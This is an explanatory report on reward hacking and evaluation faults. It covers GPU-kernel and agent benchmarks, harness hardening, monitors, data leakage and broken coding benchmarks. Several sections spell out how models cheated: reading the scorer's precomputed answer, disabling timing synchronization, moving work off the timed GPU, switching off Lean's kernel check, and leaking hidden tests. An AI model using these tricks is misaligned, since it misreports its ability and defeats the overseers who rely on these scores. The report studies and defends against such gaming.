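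CUDA experts then looked for answers that merely called PyTorch or hard-coded the output. On 50 test tasks with 15 attempts each, the untrained model gave such an answer at least once on 10 tasks. After training on correctness and speed alone, it did so on 16 tasks, and after training with the full reward, on 8. (The paper's text gives 10 instead of 16, but its table adds up to 16.) The review and the cap probably helped, though with only 50 tasks, chance could explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues also reviewed every successful program by hand before counting it.

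### Honest optimizations flagged as cheating

Li and colleagues had first tried a simpler defence, a script that scans the code for forbidden patterns. The developers of an earlier model, Kevin-32B, had used one to give no reward to answers containing PyTorch operations, but the model still learned to return the reference program with one comment added, for a reported speedup of 1.004. A stricter script would catch more copies, but it would also reject good programs, because a program with several operations can sensibly leave some of them to PyTorch.

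People can also misjudge which programs are cheating. One of Li and colleagues' examples of reward hacking is a program for the diagonal matrix task that scales each row with a line of PyTorch, with a reported speedup of 64.4. It is correct for every input. It breaks the rules if the task is to write CUDA code, but it is a good answer to a request for a faster program.

*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a personal blog post, describes a false alarm in a METR challenge in which people write fast GPU kernels and Claude reviews them for cheating. The blogger added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary tuning setting in the GPU language Triton. The program passed the correctness tests and Claude judged it legitimate, but the system still marked it as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. It was slightly slower than the blogger's baseline, at about 423,000 elements per second against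 roughly 430,000. This is one person's report and the cause is unknown. Since the review was favourable, the fault may lie in how the harness turned the review into a verdict.

False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 2% of programs cheat, and a reviewer catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest programs. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewer flags 18 cheats and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are wrong. In training, those honest programs would get zero reward, just as broken ones do, and the model would learn to avoid whatever triggered the alarm.

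### Models that attack and repair a harness

Many harnesses need repair, and repairing each one by hand is slow. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without showing them the checking code. The models cheated successfully on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers use widely, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

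Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic procedure in which weaker models repair each harness in preparation for stronger ones:

1. Separation: The system runs a known solution, notes which files it changes, and sends only files of that kind to a fresh container for checking. For KernelBench, a separate process also measures the GPU time.
2. Attack: A model reads the task and the checking code and gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the work. A judge model confirms any exploit.
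3. Repair: A model changes the checking code, the environment or the list of files that may cross over.
4. Validation: A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't weakened the test. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a new agent that sees only the task must still be able to solve it.
5. Repetition: The attacker starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

One KernelBench task asks for a faster way to average a large array. The system needed five repairs:

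| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| The candidate could overwrite the saved reference answers | Send only the solution file to the checking container |
| It could read those answers | Run it before the reference program produces them |
| It could alter the reference program | Run it as a user with few permissions and protect the reference |
| It could do the work while the harness checked outputs and skip it while the clock ran | Check the output of every timed run |
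| It could store one result and reuse it | Give every run a new input |

The last repair had to create and discard inputs one at a time, because each takes up about 8 GB. Three more attacks then failed, and the system classed the task as robust. However, the harness timed only the GPU, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, later exploited this by moving the calculation to the CPU. Timing the whole call as well would have exposed the exploit.

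GPT-5.6-Terra made the repairs on KernelBench, and GPT-5.6-Luna made those on Terminal Bench and the automatically generated tasks of SETA. Three stronger models then attacked the repaired environments, with three attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the original environment, after separation, and after the full procedure.

| Tasks | Attacker | Without the checking code | With the checking code |
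|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0 → 0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |
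| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |

The weaker models' repairs hold up fairly well against stronger attackers that can't read the checking code, but poorly against those that can. When it could read the code, Opus 5 beat 89% of the hardened KernelBench tasks on at least one of its three attempts. Many benchmarks publish their checking code, so this access is realistic.

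Separation provided nearly all of the protection on KernelBench when the attackers couldn't see the code, and almost none when they could. The figures count an attack only if the reported speedup was at least 10, so they exclude a fake speedup of 3, for example, even though it would beat most of the honest results on that benchmark.

After the repairs, honest agents' success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their earlier levels on Terminal Bench and KernelBench, but fell by 4 to 8 points on SETA. When Zeng and colleagues removed the validation step on Terminal Bench, Opus 5's honest success rate dropped from 91% to 71%. One repair accepted all 11 saved honest solutions but blocked a new one that needed an extra file. The fresh agent exposed the problem, and the next version allowed the file.

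The repairs worked much better when the weaker attacker could read the checking code. After all the repairs, Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal Bench with the code in view was 63%, compared with 91% when the weaker attacker could not read the code. A procedure that collected attacks first and repaired once, with the same validation, left the rate at 83%. It cost $0.24 per task in model fees, against $1.45 for the full procedure, so part of the difference between the two may come from the extra spending.

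### What isolation leaves open

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, sort harness faults by the condition that each one breaks:

1. The agent can't see protected information, such as hidden answers.
2. It can't change anything that belongs to the checker.
3. Its work reaches the checker only through declared files.
4. The score comes from a trusted source.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed results count as failures.
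6. Logs and leftover files don't leak into later runs.
7. A passing result means what the benchmark's designers intended.

They wrote the first six as rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems. A program that enumerates the model's possible states confirmed that safe settings never break a rule and that an honest agent can still succeed. The proof covers only a simplified model, so someone still has to show that a real harness behaves like it.

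Zheng and colleagues also collected 456 agent runs, and human annotators judged that 314 of them (69%) contained an exploit or an attempt at one. The collection includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, so this share does not show how often exploits occur in ordinary use. They also worked out which exploits each protection would have made impossible. A separate environment for the checker removes the problem in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of the first four conditions. Running the agent as a user with few permissions removes roughly half the problems with the first two. Blocking the network removes only 2%. No protection they examined helps with the fifth or seventh condition, which concern how the checker interprets a result.

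In one reported case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. Its submission turned on the debugging option that skips the kernel check, then gave a meaningless proof. The harness rebuilt the project in an isolated environment, as designed, and gave the submission full marks. Isolation kept the agent from accessing the checker, but the submitted file could still turn it off.

BenchShield also monitors runs from outside the agent's environment. In a test of 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126, and 96% of those were right. It never certified a deliberate exploit as clean. Of 50 honest agents working on tasks with a known weakness, it wrongly flagged 3 and gave no verdict on 10. A model that saw only the agent's transcript and the test result was right 36% of the time.

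### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Sometimes the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. In one case, an agent deleted a login protection that it was supposed to keep. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to detect these contradictions before any agent starts work.

One model writes a Lean specification from the description and the code, without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into Lean. The system then connects the two files. If the description requires rounding 2.5 up to 3 but a test requires 2, Lean proves by calculation that no program can satisfy both. The proof covers only the Lean versions. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of these proofs and judged 52 faithful to the original task, so misformalization affects this method too.

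SpecGuard was tested on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved a contradiction in 51.1% of them and wrongly reported no contradiction in 8.1%, against 39.8% for a panel of model judgments. This comparison favors SpecGuard because it gave no answer for 34.9% of the tasks, while the panel always answered. SpecGuard therefore detected about 57% of the contradictions and the panel about 60%. SpecGuard also raised more false alarms on sound tasks, 6.0% against 2.3%. Its advantages are that it abstains when unsure and that anyone can recheck its proofs. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, it reported nine and proved eight.

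### Whether repeated repair converges

Wafer is optimistic that every exploit its team catches makes the next one harder. The best evidence for this comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used weaker models to improve the harnesses over repeated rounds. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5's success rate when it could see the code fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

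The gains shrank, though, from 19 percentage points over the first two rounds to 4 over the last five. If they kept shrinking at the pace of the last ten rounds, the rate would level off near 55%, although a projection from three data points is very rough. The procedure can also end once its own attacker stops finding exploits, so it may converge on a harness that resists only that attacker. Zeng and colleagues call the "robust" label an empirical result and don't claim that it guarantees security.

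The Qwen team takes the opposite view in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Before training a model to fix bugs in real software, the team removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Runs in which the model then tampered with the tests or the harness passed less often than average. But the model fetched a published solution in 4% of runs, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall.

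The team then added a monitor that reads each run's commands and penalizes suspicious ones. An AI reviewer kept adding new tricks to the monitor's list during training. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, flagged as cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

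A developer who saw only the last row would have chosen the worse model. However, the monitor determines which passes count as clean, so any exploit it misses is counted as clean. The experiment also compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show that a fixed monitor would have failed.

The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem doesn't rule out a sound check for a particular task, as con-leche's correctness proof shows. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a narrower argument that fits the evidence better. Written requirements can differ from what people want, test conditions can differ from the world, and in a changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. For example, the requirements for a data store might omit that it must save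 arbitrary values, and its tests might use only predictable ones.

The results from BenchShield suggest that both sides are partly right. Developers can close most of the routes by which an agent reads answers or alters the checker, and stronger models are no better at crossing a well-enforced boundary unless it contains a bug. Repeated attacks are a good way to find such bugs. But isolation can't add a requirement the checker lacks, and a stronger model may be better at noticing the gap. Testing the disagreement directly would require training a model at length against a hardened harness and measuring its work with a separate check, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

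## Data leakage and evaluation bugs in machine-learning research

The usual evidence that a new training method produces better models is their score on test data, which consists of examples they did not see during training. The score estimates how well a model would do on other examples of the same kind, but it does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular one.

A model's test score has a margin of error even when researchers do everything right. If the model's accuracy on all possible questions is a, its score on n randomly drawn questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a = 80% and n = 1,000, that is 1.26 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 77.5% and 82.5%.

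A model can also score well for the wrong reason. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The wording of the questions probably gave clues to the answers, though nobody has established how.

### How test information leaks into a result

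Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a model or its developers, so that the measured performance is too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it more broadly as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their survey sorts it into eight types under three headings:

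- **Training and test data are not properly separate.** Researchers have no test set at all, prepare the data or select input variables using all of it, or leave duplicates that end up on both sides.
- **The inputs encode the answer.** One study predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test data come from the wrong population.** Some test cases are older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out the difficult cases, as when a study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline ones.

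The 2022 survey counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), counted 294. The project's web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts include only known cases, so they don't show how common leakage is. Some of the underlying reviews checked a defined sample, and the share of papers with pitfalls (not all of them leakage) ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 62 in radiology. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a later review in which 45% of the brain-imaging studies in a meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage.

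Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies claiming that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of the studies had leakage. In one, researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another the inputs included stand-ins for civil war itself. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

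*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much each type of leakage inflates a result, using up to 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct evaluation and a leaky one that differed in a single step, then compared their AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

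| Kind of leakage | Example | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing all the data together | Scaling each column by its mean over training and test data | At most 0.005 |
| Choosing a model by test score | Trying several configurations and keeping the best | 0.040 |
| Choosing a random seed by test score | Reporting the best of ten runs | 0.045 |
| Copied cases | The same record in training and test data | Above 0.07 in extreme settings |
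| Ignoring time | Training on data from after the test period | 0.023 on 14 datasets with real dates |
| Inputs that encode the answer | Blood-pressure drugs | Not measured |

The problem in the first row of the table gets the most attention in textbooks but had little effect. Choosing by test score had the largest effect on datasets of ordinary size (half the datasets had fewer than about 1,900 rows), and the gain from picking a lucky seed disappeared by 5,000 rows. The study is a single-author preprint and covers tabular data, so the ranking may not hold for images or text.

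### The best of 200 equal models

Suppose a team trains 200 models, each of which would answer exactly 80% of all possible questions correctly. It tests them on the same 1,000 questions and reports the best. If the scores are independent, the highest of 200 lies on average about 2.75 standard errors above the true value, so the apparent gain is

2.75 × 1.26 ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The team reports a score of about 83.5%, but the real gain is zero. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score, 81.2% to 85.8%, excludes the true value because the formula assumes that the team chose the model before seeing its score.

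The table gives the expected gain in percentage points for other cases, still with equally good models at 80%.

| Models compared | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Real models from one team tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks the gain. If the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.75, the gain halves to about 1.7 points.

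Testing the winner once on 1,000 new questions would bring its expected score back to 80%, but on the old questions its score would stay inflated. The team drew those questions at random, but the sample is fixed from then on, so a search can exploit it much as it exploits a systematic error in a checker.

It is hard to tell how much the reuse of test sets has distorted scores on well-known benchmarks. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Roth takes this as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues instead blamed slightly harder images, since models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. Their explanation fits the arithmetic better, because picking the best of 10,000 independent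 models with 75% accuracy on the old set's 50,000 images would add only about 0.7 points. Deliberate tuning could add more, but 11 points would be a lot.

### Agents that do research tasks

AI agents can run many more experiments than people can, and some tamper with the scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found cheating in 0.7% of OpenAI o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

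In one case, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched the running process for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also switched off the synchronization that the timing depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

METR suspects that the agents cheated more on RE-Bench than on HCAST because they could read the entire scoring function. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR read every run by hand in three families of RE-Bench tasks, while on HCAST it relied on another model to flag suspicious runs. Telling the agents not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in this way, although the testers earned more for higher scores.

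By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unusable. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

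| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting these runs as failures assumes it never could, and counting them as successes assumes it always could. The true figure probably lies between 11.3 hours and the highest estimate, though sampling error or cheating that METR missed could put it outside that range. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR called none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

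Keeping the test data away from the agent helps a great deal in preventing evaluation gaming. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave agents the paper, code and data for 12 scientific prediction tasks and asked them to improve the published result. In 5 of the 12, the agents gamed the evaluation by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set, tuning their models with test data, changing the scoring script or hard-coding outputs. Zhong and colleagues note that this didn't require bad intent, since many of the original repositories had no fixed data split or clear metric.

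They then rebuilt 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks so that agents saw only training and validation data. A separate agent scored the submitted models on the hidden test set, and another audited each run and flagged nothing. Auditors from three model families had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so the clean audits are decent evidence that the new design works, though they don't rule out subtler leakage.

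At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. However, the table of gains lists the best of four agents for each benchmark, chosen by test score, so the smallest gains, such as 1.1% and 1.4%, could be partly luck. Averages for a single agent avoid this problem, and they ranged from 4.4% for OpenAI's Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In AI-written papers, the same kind of selection can happen without readers seeing it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write them up. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which put a known ceiling on the score a system could legitimately achieve. Neither system used the test data during training, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, even when the training or validation results were weak. A language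 model asked to detect such faults was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper and 74% when also given the logs and code.

More recent auditors also make mistakes. In a test for *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), all three AI auditors failed to notice that an agent's report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate its model.

### Two faulty coding benchmarks

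SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real problems reported on GitHub. The model sees the report and the old code, and hidden tests from the original human fix determine whether it passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the report, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features not requested in the report.

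That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are sound. A model with no information beyond the report would be unlikely to score above about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Models benefited from knowing details that the problem report left out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem texts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled from release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required.

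OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI investigators supervised by researchers found 200 (27.4%), and human reviewers found 249 (34.1%). Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed others. In a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside user who reported auditing the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

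Most of these faults lead to false rejections, as unprovable statements did in miniF2F. Others lead to false accepts because the tests are too thin to catch an incomplete fix. The AI-assisted review found thin tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the human reviewers in 9.4%. By either count, at least 23% of the tasks had some other fault, which would usually make correct work fail. A model that passes 80.3% must therefore have passed some of those too, perhaps by guessing, following the project's conventions, remembering the answer or copying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

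### Faults outside the verifier

Many of these faults can be sorted into specification, checker and harness faults. A test set drawn from the wrong population is a specification fault, because the score doesn't measure what the researchers wanted to measure. So is a hidden test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention, which resembles a misformalized theorem. A scoring script that calculates its metric wrongly is a checker fault. When o3 took the answer from the scorer's memory, the fault was in the harness.

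When a team tests 200 models and picks the best, the error is treating the winner's score as if the team had tested only one model. It fits none of these categories, because the questions are fair, the script marks the answers correctly and the harness reports the right score for every model. The specification could include the rule "test only once", but a script that checks one model at a time cannot enforce it.

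Training on a benchmark's solutions is not verifier exploitation, because it happens before the verifier runs. A memorized proof is still valid, so this contamination does not make a Lean theorem less certain. It does inflate a prover's score on miniF2F, which is only an estimate of how the prover would do on new problems.

The best way to test the comparison is to repair the fault and see what happens to old results. Lean's developers can recheck saved proofs after fixing a kernel bug. Researchers can likewise recompute a miscalculated metric if they kept the model's predictions, and OpenAI could rewrite a bad coding test and rerun old solutions. If test rows got into the training data, researchers can remove them and retrain the model.

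Researchers cannot restore a test set in this way after using it to make many choices, because the models they kept already reflect information from it. With a complete log of the attempts, a team can estimate the inflation, as in the example of the 200 models, but the log usually doesn't include other teams' choices. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which limits how much each query reveals so that researchers can reuse the same test data with known guarantees, but it has to be in place from the start.

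The remaining option is to collect new data. Researchers studying civil wars would have to wait for more wars to occur. New coding problems cost money, and the benchmark's makers have to keep the answers out of training sets and off the web. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that find answers online during the test, which inflates scores even on benchmarks that were initially clean.

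### Is theorem proving a good guide to automated AI research?

Theorem proving has advanced quickly because a program can try millions of ideas and check each one with little computation. People who expect AI research to advance the same way can point out that much of it also has a number to improve, such as a model's error after a fixed amount of training or the running time of a GPU kernel. Agents have already beaten experts on some of these tasks, including training small language models. The safeguards also carry over. Zhong and colleagues kept the test data themselves and accepted only finished work from the agent, much as Comparator keeps its own copy of the theorem and accepts only a proof.

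But a lot of research has no such number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 in model fees, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clearly rejected, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out such problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

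Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the failures are less likely to be due to a quirk of one model or its software.

Theorem proving also depends on human judgement, since someone has to choose the statement and confirm that it means what people intend, but the person's share of the work is much smaller than in machine-learning research. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check only a short statement and its definitions, and could leave checking the proof to the kernels. A result such as "this training method works better" has no short statement that a machine can settle. Whether to believe it depends on what else the team tried, which data it used and how it chose what to report, and Luo and colleagues found that readers can learn little of this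 from the paper alone.

Theorem proving is therefore a useful guide to the part of AI research in which a team can fix the measure in advance and keep enough fresh test data out of the agent's reach. It is a much less useful guide to choosing questions or deciding when the evidence is good enough, where the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed.

METR warned in 2025 that research on making AI systems more capable has more robust measures of success than research on aligning them with human intentions. Reward hacking could therefore slow the automation of alignment research while capabilities research continues.
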